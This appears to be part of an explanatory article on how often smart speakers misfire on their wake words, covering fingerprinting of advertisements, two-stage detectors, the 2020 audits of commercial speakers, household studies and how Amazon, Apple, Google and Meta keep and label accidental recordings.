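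The researchers proposed a compromise in which the speaker transcribes what it hears and contacts the server only if the transcript contains a command or question. It would first send just the short clip with the wake word, then forward the request only if the server confirmed the wake word. This would avoid uploading most accidental recordings, but it requires a speaker powerful enough to transcribe speech. Newer hardware makes that more practical. In 2025 Amazon announced an Echo chip that it said improved wake-word detection "by over 50%". The company didn't specify whether this meant fewer false accepts, fewer missed calls or something else, so the figure can't be compared with any of the rates above.

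### Fingerprints of advertisements

An advertisement in which an actor says "Alexa" is difficult for these checks because the wake word is real and a plausible request often follows it. Amazon deals with known advertisements by recognizing the recording itself, a method called acoustic fingerprinting. Amazon's *Why Alexa won't wake up when she hears her name*, published before the 2019 Super Bowl, explains the method.

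The software measures how much energy a sound has at different pitches and times and arranges the measurements in a grid. For each two-by-two block of the grid, it adds and subtracts the four values according to a fixed rule. Whether the result is positive or negative determines one bit, and the sequence of bits is the fingerprint.

The software reports a match when the share of bits that differ between two audio fingerprints is low enough. Fingerprints of two people saying "Alexa" differ in about half their bits, as two random sequences would. Two recordings of the same advertisement produce fingerprints that differ in far fewer bits, even when one recording was made from a television across a living room.

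Noise makes a match harder to establish, so the software needs a longer sample. Suppose a noisy recording of an advertisement differs from the stored fingerprint in 40 percent of its bits. With 100 bits, that is 40 differences, which could be a coincidence, since random sequences of that length usually differ in 40 to 60 places. With 1,000 bits, it is 400 differences, when chance would usually give between about 470 and 530. (Neighboring bits overlap, so a real system would need more of them than this simple calculation suggests.)

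Amazon applies the method in several places. An Echo compares each apparent wake word with a small set of fingerprints stored on the device, and if it finds a match, it neither wakes nor uploads anything. Amazon's servers hold a much larger set and can also use the audio that follows the wake word.

For broadcasts that Amazon doesn't know about in advance, the servers compare a request with some of the others arriving at about the same time. If it matches requests from at least two other customers, the servers treat it as a broadcast and ignore it. They also keep the new fingerprint for a while, in case viewers play the same program later. According to Fortune (2018), Amazon said this could stop 80 to 90 percent of devices from responding to an unexpected broadcast. The devices that stay silent still send audio to Amazon, because this check runs on its servers.

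Schönherr and colleagues examined the fingerprints stored on their first-generation Echo. The device had room for 50, and Amazon replaced about 40 of them each week, mostly with fingerprints of current advertisements for its own products. Nine of the fingerprints on the device in May 2020 dated from 2017.

When the researchers played commercials that weren't in the Echo's database, it sometimes reported a match anyway. Those errors did no harm, since an Echo should ignore any commercial, but a false match when someone is actually addressing the Echo would leave them without an answer. The Echo also periodically uploaded a list of the fingerprints it had matched. The researchers warned that Amazon could use these lists to work out what a household watches, but they didn't show that it had.

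### Why the error rates don't multiply

Multiplying the error rates of several checks gives their combined error rate only if the errors are independent, meaning that a clip the detector wrongly accepts is no more likely than any other clip to be wrongly accepted by the checker. For example, if a detector wrongly accepts one clip in 1,000 and a checker wrongly accepts one in 100, both would wrongly accept one clip in 100,000 if their errors were independent.

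In practice, the second checker is much more likely to accept a false activation than it would be if its errors were independent of the detector's. It receives only clips that the detector has already found similar to the wake word. "A letter" has much the same sounds as "Alexa" whichever program analyzes it, and the two programs may have learned from the same recordings.

Gruenstein and colleagues reported that Google's checker, on its own, made 0.03 false accepts an hour and missed 3.1 percent of genuine calls. They then put a detector in front of it and tried four settings.

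| FA/h, detector alone | FA/h, detector and checker | Calls missed, detector alone | Calls missed, detector and checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.006 | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.2% | 3.5% |

At the strictest setting, the detector made one false accept every two hours and the checker, on its own, made one every 33 hours. If these errors were independent and each second were a separate clip, the two programs would make 0.5 × 0.03 / 3,600 shared errors per hour, or one in about 27 years of continuous listening. The measured rate was one in about 167 hours, well over a thousand times higher. That rate comes from only five or six events in 924 hours of television sound, but counting error could not plausibly explain so large a difference.

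The correct calculation uses a conditional probability:

P(both accept) = P(detector accepts) × P(checker accepts, given that the detector did)

The last term has to come from a test on clips that the detector has already accepted, and it changes with the detector's threshold. The same checker passed 1.2 percent of the detector's false accepts at the strictest setting in the table but only 0.2 percent at the most lenient, because the lenient detector sent it many more weak matches, which are easy to reject. A lenient detector may also partly explain why Microsoft's server rejected such a large share of Cortana's triggers. The percentage a check rejects is therefore a poor measure of its quality unless the detector in front of it stays the same.

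The same principle can improve a single detector. *To Wake-up or Not to Wake-up* (Saidutta, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2023) splits the decision into three questions: whether the sound is speech, whether the speech resembles a wake word, and which wake word it is. The probability of each later answer is conditional on the earlier ones, so the program can multiply the probabilities without assuming independence. This reduced false accepts by up to a factor of eight, and by up to a factor of seven on recordings unlike those used in training.

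Designers can also try to make the two programs less alike, so that they make fewer of the same mistakes. *Robust Wake-Up Word Detection by Two-stage Multi-resolution Ensembles* (2023) describes a checker that combines the detector's analysis with that of a differently designed network, which processes the sound at a different time resolution.

Genuine calls also have to pass every check, so adding a check that can only reject either increases the number of missed calls or leaves it unchanged. The combined miss rate is at least the highest single rate and at most the sum of the rates. In the top row of Google's table, the detector missed 4.1 percent of calls, the checker missed 3.1 percent, and together they missed 5.6 percent. The combined rate was below the 7.2 percent sum because mumbled calls often failed both checks.

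A later check can recover missed calls only if it also reviews sounds that an earlier check rejected. *Progressive Voice Trigger Detection* (2020) describes a system that does this by giving each sound an early score and, where necessary, a later one based on more audio. At one false accept per 100 hours, the system missed 66 percent fewer genuine calls than the early score alone, and the average delay increased by 17 percent. The device has to keep analyzing sounds it would otherwise have discarded, so it also processes more speech that nobody addressed to it.

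### Learning from the user's reaction

People often show that an assistant has misjudged them by saying "stop" or "I didn't ask you", or by repeating a command that it ignored. In September 2026, Saraswat and colleagues at Samsung presented a check that learns from these reactions. It runs after speech recognition and before the assistant responds.

If a user cancels or ignores a response, the software treats the activation as probably unintended. If the user repeats a command soon after the software blocked it, the software treats the request as genuine. It then stores a short description of the conditions, such as the type of background noise, the number of words and the speed of the speech, but no audio or transcript. When similar conditions recur, the software adds these descriptions to the instructions for a language model, which classifies the new activation as intended or unintended.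 The tests used Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model that Samsung had not trained for the task.

The researchers used 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, of which human reviewers had marked 1,309 as unintended. For each interaction, the language model scored its confidence that the activation was unintended, and the system blocked the response if the score reached a threshold. The researchers compared the model's results with and without the stored descriptions.

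| Threshold | Unintended activations intercepted, without learning | Unintended activations intercepted, with learning | Genuine requests blocked, without learning | Genuine requests blocked, with learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 55.3% | 43.2% | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | 25.4% | 40.7% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.8% | 18.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% |

(The figures for genuine requests cover the 2,258 that had some difficulty, such as background noise or a cut-off recording. The other 100 were clean.)

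At a threshold of 0.90, the system with learning intercepted 533 unintended activations, compared with 333 without it, and blocked fewer genuine requests. However, 776 of the 1,309 unintended activations, or 59.3 percent, still got through. At 0.85, the system with learning intercepted fewer unintended activations than the one without it but also blocked far fewer genuine requests. At 0.95, it intercepted more unintended activations but also blocked more genuine requests.

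Some of the improvement may come from testing the system on examples it had already learned from. The researchers built the stored descriptions from 180 interactions that the model had originally misjudged, and these were also part of the data behind the table. At 0.90, total errors fell by 298, from 1,221 to 923, and the reused interactions could account for up to 180 of that drop.

A separate test on new interactions produced the paper's headline result, a 54 percent reduction in errors. Saraswat and colleagues selected another 180 interactions that the original model had misjudged, so its error rate on them was 100 percent. With learning, the error rate fell to 45.7 percent, meaning the system corrected about 98 of the 180. Tossing a coin would have corrected about 90, since each interaction has only two possible answers. The result doesn't show how many errors the system would avoid in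 ordinary use, because the test included no interactions that the original model had judged correctly and the new one might get wrong.

The researchers kept each session, or continuous period of use, in only one of the two groups of 180. The same user could appear in both groups, however, so the system might have been tested on a person it had already learned from, with the same television in the background. This is a reasonable test of whether the system can adapt to a familiar user, but it provides no evidence about new users, for whom it has no reactions to learn from. The researchers also did not check how accurately the software interprets reactions. Silence after an answer might mean that nobody had asked a question, or that the user was satisfied.

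## How often smart speakers misfire in controlled tests and in homes

In 2020, two research groups published large audits of how often smart speakers activate by mistake. Dubois and colleagues played television shows to seven speakers, and Schönherr and colleagues played television, news and other recordings to eleven. In both audits, a speaker running Microsoft's Cortana had the most misfires. The two groups got very different results for some other speakers, including Apple's HomePod. Manufacturers have updated their software since then, so the results describe speakers as they worked in late 2019 and 2020.

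### Twelve television shows in a cabinet

Dubois and colleagues chose television because it has many voices and comes with captions. They rejected audiobooks, since most have a single narrator and people don't talk the way books are written. They selected 217 episodes of 12 Netflix shows, totaling 134 hours and 1.06 million words. Speech ranged from 76 words a minute in *Narcos*, a crime drama partly in Spanish, to 177 in *Gilmore Girls*.

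The speakers were a Google Home Mini, a HomePod, a Harman Kardon Invoke running Cortana, and four Echo Dots (two second-generation and two third-generation). An Echo Dot responds to one wake word at a time, so the researchers replayed the shows to test "Alexa", "Amazon", "Computer" and "Echo" on both generations. This made eleven combinations of speaker and wake word.

The smart speakers stood side by side in a sound-insulated cabinet, near ordinary loudspeakers that played the shows at about the volume of casual conversation. Each smart speaker started from factory settings with a new account, and the researchers restarted all of them before every episode. A camera recorded when their lights came on, and this record almost always matched Amazon's and Google's logs.

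The group played all 134 hours twice in Boston in November 2019 and twice in London in January 2020, without the Invoke, which was not on sale in the UK. In February 2020 they returned to the clips that had caused misfires in Boston and played each one ten more times. (The Invoke got only two replays, in December, because of a service outage.)

If a speaker misfired at the same point in both of the original plays, Dubois and colleagues counted one distinct misactivation. These were the three highest totals in Boston:

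| Speaker and wake word | Distinct misactivations in 134 hours | Per hour, all shows | Per hour, worst show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invoke, "Cortana" | 54 | 0.40 | 0.93 (*The West Wing*) |
| Echo Dot, 2nd generation, "Echo" | 53 | 0.40 | 0.95 (*Riverdale*) |
| HomePod, "Hey Siri" | 51 | 0.38 | 0.58 (*Greenleaf*) |

The audit's best-known figure, 0.95 misactivations an hour, comes from the last column. It is the rate for one Echo Dot during one show, with ten misactivations in about ten and a half hours. Across all 12 shows, the same speaker misactivated less than half as often. Eleven combinations and 12 shows gave 132 such rates, each based on a handful of events, so the highest is probably high partly by chance.

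On their project website, Dubois and colleagues instead attribute the 0.95 to the Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. That looks like a mistake, because in their paper the Home Mini's highest rate for any show is 0.60, during *The Big Bang Theory*.

### What the speakers mistook for their wake words

Shows with more talk generally caused more misactivations per hour. *The West Wing* caused the most, 4.26 an hour across the eleven combinations, or about 0.39 for each. *Narcos* caused the most per word, 6.21 for every 10,000 words across the eleven, and much of the dialogue that triggered them was in Spanish. The researchers also noticed that heavy accents, quiet voices and singing set speakers off.

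Some recurring triggers had little in common with the wake word. "I care about" and "I messed up" both woke an Echo Dot set to "Alexa". In many cases, the researchers could not wake the speaker by reading the captions aloud themselves. A list of risky phrases therefore can't fully explain these activations, because the actor's voice, the music behind it or the acoustics of the cabinet must also have contributed.

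### The same episodes on another day and in another country

Most of the misactivations in Boston occurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs. The Home Mini was the most consistent speaker, but only 20.7 percent of its misactivations occurred in more than three quarters of the runs, compared with 17.7 percent for the HomePod.

The Echo Dots also seemed to improve. Some clips that had reliably woken a speaker in November woke it in fewer than a quarter of the February replays, and this happened more often with Echo Dots than with other speakers. Dubois and colleagues suspected that Amazon's detectors were adapting to the audio, perhaps by learning the voices.

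Some decline would appear even if nothing had changed. A clip with a 50 percent chance of waking a speaker will wake it on both of two plays a quarter of the time, so it can look fully reliable at first and then fail on later plays. But this applies to every speaker, so it doesn't explain why the strong declines were concentrated among the Echo Dots. Amazon may have updated its detector over the winter.

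The Boston and London tests had very few triggers in common. Most of the Amazon combinations shared none, and the Home Mini shared the most, with five. This isn't surprising, because most triggers rarely recur even in the same room.

It is harder to explain why every speaker except the Echo Dots set to "Amazon" had more misactivations in Boston than in London. The British devices may have had detectors trained on British speech. This is plausible for Amazon at least, since Schönherr and colleagues found separate models for American and British English on the Echo they took apart. But the cabinets and rooms also differed, and the London test took place two months later. Isolating the effect of the regional software would require running both versions in the same room.

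### Eleven speakers in a soundproof chamber

Schönherr and colleagues placed their speakers about a meter from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber and taped a light sensor over each speaker's indicator. Every so often, they played all the wake words and restarted the speakers if one didn't respond, because a speaker that had crashed would otherwise look like one that never misfired.

They played each 24-hour set of recordings twice and kept only the triggers that recurred at least once in ten replays. Two reviewers then independently checked a video of each event against the group's strict definition of an accidental trigger.

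These are the results for the seven speakers with English wake words:

| Wake word | Television (120 hours) | News (96 hours) | Reading aloud (72 hours) | Total (288 hours) | Per hour | Dinner parties (24 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cortana or Hey Cortana | 94 | 44 | 59 | 197 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Alexa | 31 | 22 | 46 | 99 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Computer | 31 | 9 | 37 | 77 | 0.27 | 3 |
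| Amazon | 38 | 12 | 7 | 57 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Echo | 18 | 4 | 21 | 43 | 0.15 | 0 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 3 | 2 | 11 | 16 | 0.06 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.03 | 1 |

The dinner parties have their own column because Schönherr and colleagues left them out of the totals they discuss, though the bottom row of their table includes them. These recordings come from 20 real homes where four people cooked, ate and talked, so they are closer to ordinary life around a smart speaker than anything else in either audit.

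The ranking at dinner was quite different. Cortana, by far the worst speaker overall, had one trigger. Google's speaker had seven, or 0.29 an hour, about five times its rate on the other recordings. "Amazon" had the most, with ten. These small counts come from one set of recordings and could easily change with different guests, but they suggest that a speaker with few misfires during television won't necessarily have few during dinner.

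Even among the larger counts, the type of speech affected wake words differently. "Alexa" had 0.64 triggers an hour when people read aloud and 0.26 during television, while "Amazon" had 0.10 and 0.32. An auditor could therefore make either wake word look better by choosing the recordings.

An earlier pilot by members of the Boston group suggests the same. As Consumer Reports described in *Smart Speakers That Listen When They Shouldn't* (2019), the researchers set one Echo to each of the four wake words and played the speakers three audiobooks and nine episodes of *Gilmore Girls*. The audiobooks caused 63 false activations in 21 hours, or three per hour across all four Echos. The television episodes caused ten. If each episode lasted about 45 minutes, that is about 1.5 per hour, half the rate for the audiobooks.

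Sounds other than speech rarely triggered the speakers. Schönherr and colleagues played about six hours of environmental noise and recorded no triggers on any speaker.

### Different languages and voices

To compare languages, Schönherr and colleagues played the same episodes of the sitcom *Modern Family* in English and dubbed into German, and switched most of the smart speakers to German for the dubbed version.

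| Wake word | Triggers in 24 hours, English | Triggers in 24 hours, German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alexa | 6 | 1 |
| Computer | 9 | 1 |
| Echo | 4 | 3 |
| Amazon | 12 | 13 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 1 | 2 |
| Hey Siri | 1 | 2 |

"Computer" and "Alexa" misfired much less often in German, while the other wake words barely changed. Amazon, Google and Apple use different detection software for German, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the language from that of the software. The distinction hardly matters for a German household, which gets both together.

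The Invoke had no German or Chinese setting, so it listened for an English "Cortana" whatever the language. It triggered 44 times in 96 hours of American news (0.46 an hour), 38 times in 12 hours of a Chinese newscast (3.2 an hour), and 29 times in 12 hours of the German *Tagesschau* (2.4 an hour).

Along with the Spanish dialogue in *Narcos*, this suggests that a speaker may misfire more often in a home where people speak a language its detector wasn't built for. But the Invoke had fewer triggers during the German version of *Modern Family* (17) than during the English one (23). The three Chinese smart speakers and one German one in the audit also rarely responded to English. Baidu's had no triggers in 13 days of recordings, and Tencent's, the worst of the four, had 15.

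Schönherr and colleagues compared male and female voices by playing 48 hours of each from a collection of audiobook readings. The seven smart speakers with English wake words triggered 95 times on women's voices and 96 times on men's. Differences between individual readers seemed to matter more. For "Alexa", the two 24-hour samples of women's voices caused 9 and 22 triggers, and the two of men's voices caused 19 and 14. The test covered only adults reading clearly from books, so it doesn't show whether children's voices or strong accents would change the number of triggers.

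### Why the audits disagree

The largest disagreement is over the HomePod. Dubois and colleagues counted 0.38 misactivations an hour, while Schönherr and colleagues counted 0.03. For "Alexa", Schönherr and colleagues found the higher rate, 0.34 triggers an hour on a third-generation Echo Dot. Dubois and colleagues tested the same model and measured no more than 0.18 an hour in any show.

Part of the difference comes from how the groups treated triggers that rarely recur. Dubois and colleagues would count a clip that woke a speaker at least once in two plays. If the clip has a probability p of waking the speaker each time it plays, this happens with probability 2p − p². Schönherr and colleagues would also require the clip to wake the speaker at least once in ten replays, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

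The following invented examples show how much this can matter. In every row, a person who plays the recordings once can expect ten misfires.

| Clips that can wake the speaker | Chance on each play | Expected count after two plays | Expected count after ten replays as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10% | 19 | 12 |
| 500 | 2% | 20 | 4 |

A speaker with many unreliable triggers, like the one in the last row, looks five times worse under the first method. The HomePod partly fits this description, since Schönherr and colleagues also found its triggers less repeatable than those of the Amazon and Google speakers.

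The replays can't account for the whole gap. Dubois and colleagues list 19 HomePod misactivations that occurred in at least three of their 12 runs. Only two of those runs came before the replays, so each of the 19 must have recurred in at least one of the ten replays and would have passed the stricter check. The HomePod's rate under that check would therefore be at least 0.14 misactivations an hour, five times the rate Schönherr and colleagues measured.

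The groups' different definitions don't explain the gap either, because none of the captions for the 19 misactivations contains "Siri" or a variant of it. Typical captions are "Hey, Charity" and "I'm sorry".

Schönherr and colleagues' count for "Alexa" was higher than Dubois and colleagues', even though the stricter definition and the replays should both have lowered it. The choice of recordings explains some of the difference. Schönherr and colleagues' "Alexa" rate falls from 0.34 to 0.26 an hour when only television is included, and 13 of the 31 television triggers came from *The Simpsons*. Without that show, the rate is 0.19, close to the highest that Dubois and colleagues found for any show.

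Software and acoustics probably explain much of the rest. Dubois and colleagues began testing in November 2019, and the HomePod in the other audit ran version 13.4.8 of Apple's software, which was probably newer than the version they tested. The cabinet and the soundproof chamber would have changed the sound in different ways. Dubois and colleagues saw no significant difference in a small test of some speakers outside the cabinet, and Schönherr and colleagues did not vary the distance or volume. The published results can't show how much each factor contributed.

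A twofold difference between two products in one of these audits is therefore little help to a buyer, because different recordings can reverse it. Cortana's high rate is more trustworthy because both groups found it independently, although even Cortana performed well on the dinner-party recordings.

### From hours of television to days at home

Many people first heard of this research through a much higher number. In February 2020, Dubois and colleagues posted preliminary results based on 125 hours of television and reported between 1.5 and 19 activations "per day (24 hours)", depending on the speaker. Abril (2020) covered the findings for Fortune in *Smart speakers can mistakenly record audio nearly 20 times per day*, and the full headline included "on average". But 19 was the average for the worst speaker, over 24 hours of uninterrupted television.

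The group has since withdrawn those figures. After improving their analysis, they reported a highest rate across all shows of 0.40 misfires an hour, or about ten in 24 hours instead of 19. Few homes have television or conversation near the speaker all day and night. At the same rate, five hours of exposure a day would produce two misfires.

Even two misfires is probably an overestimate, because the rate of 0.40 an hour counts distinct triggers from two plays of the same material, and a family usually watches an episode once. The Invoke had 54 distinct misactivations in 268 hours of playing time across both plays. The rate was 0.20 an hour if each occurred on only one play, and 0.40 if each occurred on both. Most misactivations rarely recurred, so the rate was probably closer to 0.20, or about one misfire in five hours.

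Counting distinct triggers can also understate how often a speaker would misfire at home. An audit counts a name that sounds like the wake word once for each place it occurs in the recordings, but a family with someone of that name might say it thirty times a day. Television scripts contain few of the phrases that a particular household repeats, and no general audit can anticipate them.

A rate per word is easier to apply to a home than a rate per hour, because silent hours don't affect it. The Invoke had about one distinct misactivation per 20,000 words. Someone who knows roughly how much speech their speaker picks up from people and television can use this rate to estimate how often it will misactivate, but the estimate assumes that their conversation resembles the dialogue in Netflix shows.

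### Recordings from people's own speakers

Besides playing television to speakers in a laboratory, researchers can examine what speakers have recorded in homes. Two groups have used the histories in Amazon and Google accounts to find out how many recordings were unintended.

In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers. A browser extension randomly chose up to five recordings from each owner's history and played them to that owner, without giving the researchers access to the audio. The owners then said who was speaking and whether that person had been talking to the assistant.

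The owners identified 1.7 percent of the recordings as television, music or other recorded sound and 2.9 percent as noise or gibberish. In another 6.3 percent, somebody was speaking but not to the assistant. Altogether, more than one recording in ten was unintended. One participant explained that a friend named Alexa often visited, and the Echo responded as if people were giving it commands.

This is a share of recordings, but the survey also allows a rough estimate of the daily rate. The median participant had 1,850 recordings and had owned the speaker for 14 months, which works out to about four recordings a day. If a little over a tenth were unintended, the speaker kept one unintended recording roughly every two days. (The calculation combines two medians, and the extension did not download the complete history for a quarter of the participants, so the real figure could be noticeably higher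 or lower.)

The figure excludes recordings that the assistant had already labeled as invalid, for example as "not intended for Alexa", so it covers only misfires that the assistant had treated as real requests. Another 14.9 percent of the recordings contained only the wake word. These are hard to classify because someone may have called the assistant and then changed their mind, or the assistant may have responded to a word on television.

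*Towards Real-time Voice Interaction Data Collection Monitoring and Ambient Light Privacy Notification*, a 2024 paper by Le, Wang and colleagues, gives more recent figures. They built a browser extension that counts the entries in an Alexa history and interviewed ten people who tried it. Seven shared their totals. Of their 51,902 records combined, 10,009 (19 percent) were unintended. The share ranged from 6.5 percent in one home to 25.2 percent in another, although each had between 10,000 and 11,100 records.

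Le and colleagues used Alexa's own labels and did not listen to the recordings. They counted any record that Alexa had marked as unintended or as "audio could not be understood". This method would overcount misfires if Alexa could not understand a genuine request that somebody mumbled, and undercount them if Alexa answered a misfire as though it were a request.

Malkin and colleagues excluded the recordings that the assistant had labeled as invalid, which were the only ones Le and colleagues counted. A household has both labeled and unlabeled unintended recordings, so their total share could be higher than either study suggests.

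Le and colleagues also asked how long each person had used Alexa, which allows a very rough estimate of the daily rate. One participant had 40 unintended records after one to six months, or between one every four or five days and slightly more than one a day. Another had 3,751 after one to two years, or between five and ten a day. The histories cover every Alexa device on an account, and the second person may have had several. Even so, an average for all homes would be a poor guide to the rate in any one home.

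Shares can also mislead when people compare households. Suppose two homes each have two misfires a day, but one family makes eight requests a day and the other makes 38. A fifth of the first family's recordings are unintended, compared with a twentieth of the second's, even though both speakers have picked up the same amount of private conversation. To compare homes with each other or with a laboratory audit, researchers also need to know how many hours of speech each speaker heard, which neither study measured.

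Both studies relied on volunteers willing to install a browser extension, a requirement that may have put off the people most worried about privacy. Seven Alexa users who also owned smart lights are not a representative sample. The best evidence from homes is therefore imprecise, though it reflects real use better than the audits, which measured misfires precisely but under conditions few homes share.

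A brief search found no later audit that plays long recordings to smart speakers and counts their misfires. The 2020 rates may therefore be too high or too low for today's speakers, including those that run Alexa+ or Gemini for Home, Google's newer home assistant. Amazon and Google could measure current rates far better than outsiders because they hold records from millions of homes, while outsiders have only the histories that account holders choose to share.

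The lack of a count for each person has already affected a lawsuit in which Alexa users accuse Amazon of recording them illegally. According to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025), a US judge allowed a class action under Washington State's consumer protection law but not one under state wiretapping laws for people who had never registered an Alexa device, who might include guests, because they had offered no way to work out how many unauthorized recordings Amazon had made of each of them. In *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court considered the plaintiffs' complaint that Amazon had failed to disclose that Alexa devices are prone to false wakes.

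## What is captured, kept and reviewed after a misfire

A misfire usually captures only a few seconds of sound. The company that receives the sound may keep a recording or transcript for a year or more, train software on it and show it to human reviewers. How long the company keeps either one depends on its rules, the user's settings and, in some cases, whether the software recognizes that nobody was calling the assistant.

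### How many seconds an assistant captures

Schönherr and colleagues saw an Echo upload a second or two of audio before the server rejected the wake word, but that figure is a minimum. It covers the half-second before the supposed wake word and roughly a second for the word itself. The Echo then needed one or two seconds to get the server's decision and stop the stream. If it kept sending audio during that time, a rejected misfire could have exposed about three seconds. When the server accepted the wake word, the upload could easily last 10 seconds or more.

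*The West Wing* has 148 words of dialogue a minute. At that rate, two seconds of audio contain about five words and 10 seconds contain about 25. Five words rarely mean much on their own, but 25 can include a diagnosis or a phone number.

Dubois and colleagues measured how long misactivations lasted by timing how long each speaker stayed lit. The HomePod's were the longest: half lasted about 4 seconds or more, a quarter at least 7, and a tenth at least 10. (A summary in the paper gives the longest median as 5 seconds instead of 4.) The longest tenth lasted at least 9 seconds on the Google Home Mini and at least 8 on a second-generation Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo". The HomePod had 51 distinct misactivations in 134 hours of television, so about five would have lasted 10 seconds or more, or about one every 26 hours.

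The time a speaker's light stays on only approximates how much audio the speaker sends. It leaves out the start of every capture, because the device adds buffered audio from before the light came on. On the Echo, it also overstates the length of captures that got an answer, because the light stays on while Alexa answers, after the upload has stopped.

Misactivations capture little speech in total. If the HomePod's misactivations lasted five seconds on average, they would add up to about two seconds per hour of television. Those seconds could still include private speech, but they are far less than continuous recording would capture.

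A misfire can go on much longer if the assistant asks a question and mistakes more conversation for the answer, though it would still count as one misfire. In 2018 an Echo sent a recording of a family's conversation to one of their contacts. According to Amazon, quoted in Fortune (Pullen, 2018), the Echo woke to a word that sounded like "Alexa" and then heard a request to send a message. Alexa asked "To whom?" and matched something in the background conversation to a name in the contact list. It then asked the family to confirm the name and heard "right".

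### What each company keeps

An assistant transcribes most of what it captures, so a company can delete a recording and still keep the transcript. The table below compares the default rules for adults. It draws on Amazon's privacy page for Alexa, Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, Google's privacy page for home devices and, for the United States, Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025).

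| | Amazon: Alexa | Apple: Siri | Google: Gemini for Home | Meta: AI glasses, US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saves audio | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Saves transcripts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Storage period | Until the user deletes them | Up to 2 years, longer for reviewed samples | 18 months | Up to 1 year |
| Other choices | Delete after 3 or 18 months, or save no audio and keep transcripts for 30 days | Opt in to saving audio | Delete after 3 or 36 months, never delete, or turn history off and keep activity for up to 24 hours | Delete by hand |
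| Human review | A small sample | Some transcripts; audio only if the user opts in | Some transcripts; audio only if the user consents | Audio and transcripts |
| Labels misfires in the user's log | Yes, as of 2024 | Not documented | Not documented | Yes, if Meta detects them |

Amazon's page lists the options for automatic deletion but gives no default period. De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026) set up new accounts in autumn 2025 for *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* and found that Amazon kept recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless the user acted. Amazon had described the same policy in a June 2019 letter to US senator Chris Coons, parts of which appear on TechYes.

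Schönherr and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2020, after asking four companies for their own assistant histories.

| Company | Let users opt out of saving audio | Storage period | What users could delete | Showed users their misfires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Yes | 3 or 18 months, if the user chose | Everything, a date range or one recording | Yes |
| Apple | Yes | Up to 24 months | Everything at once | No access to recordings |
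| Google | Yes | 3 or 18 months, if the user chose | Everything, a date range or one recording | Yes |
| Microsoft | Only by giving up speaking to Cortana | Unspecified | Everything or one recording | No |

(Apple also promised to separate recordings from details such as location and contacts after six months.)

The choices Amazon offers users have barely changed since the 2020 comparison. Apple and Google now save only text unless the user agrees to more. The comparison covered the available choices but not the defaults, so it doesn't show how much either company's default has changed. Meta, which was not in the comparison, gives American users the least choice of the four.

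### Which misfires users can find

A log of past activations is the only evidence most people have of what an assistant captured at home. Its usefulness depends on how the company stores and labels each entry.

Account holders can review false wakes in their Alexa history, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Schönherr and colleagues saw the label "Audio was not intended for Alexa" on such entries in 2020, and the household study by Le, Wang and colleagues relied on similar labels in 2024. But in BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Echo Owners Say They Can't Listen To Some Audio Snippets*, owners described entries that were labeled as not intended for their Echo and had a grayed-out play button, so they knew a misfire had happened but couldn't find out what it had captured.

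Apple stores Siri transcripts on its servers under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and is not linked to the user's Apple Account. This makes it harder to connect a misfire with a person, but it also prevents that person from looking it up. The deletion steps Apple describes apply to the history on the device. A researcher could not use Siri's server records to repeat the studies of Amazon and Google histories.

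Google's activity log may also be a poor record of misfires. According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, the company saves requests to a user's account when the history setting is on and the speaker recognizes that user's voice. Google treats an unrecognized voice as a guest's. It stores a guest's transcripts temporarily, does not train its models on them and offers guests no history, which is good for their privacy. But if the same rule applies to voices on television, an activation caused by one would leave no entry for the owner to find.

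Meta has the clearest rule for misfires on its glasses. If its systems detect that the wearer didn't mean to activate the assistant, Meta labels the recording a "false wake" and deletes it within 90 days of detection. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* explains that wearers can delete these recordings sooner from a voice activity log. Meta's notice sets no deadline for detecting a misfire, so a recording can be more than 90 days old when Meta deletes it. If Meta's systems mistake the misfire for a real request, Meta can keep the recording for up to a year.

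Google (2025) has a similar rule in its privacy notice for the Gemini app on phones. If Gemini responds to an accidental activation, it treats what it heard as normal input. The most convincing misfires, which are also the most likely to last 10 seconds or more, can therefore be kept the longest.

### Meta's storage rules in two countries

Before April 2025, users of Meta's AI glasses could turn off the storage of voice recordings. MacRumors (2025) reported that Meta then removed the option and told customers by email that they could still delete recordings in the settings. Unless the wearer deletes it, each recognized request now stays on Meta's servers for up to a year.

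The Indian version of Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) took effect on the same day as the American one but has different rules. In India, Meta saves audio only if the wearer opts in, and the wearer can also turn off transcript storage. With both settings off, Meta deletes recordings and transcripts as soon as it has processed them, and voice controls still work.

The two notices don't cover identical services, because some commands in the United States go to Meta's AI assistant. Still, the Indian rules show that glasses can take photos, make calls and answer questions by voice without Meta storing what the wearer said. Meta says it keeps American recordings to improve its products.

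### Sending and saving

Some Echo owners could once stop their recordings from reaching Amazon by having the device process the audio itself. The Washington Times (2025) listed three models with this option: the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15. Amazon ended the option on 28 March 2025, citing the expansion of Alexa's abilities with generative AI, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*.

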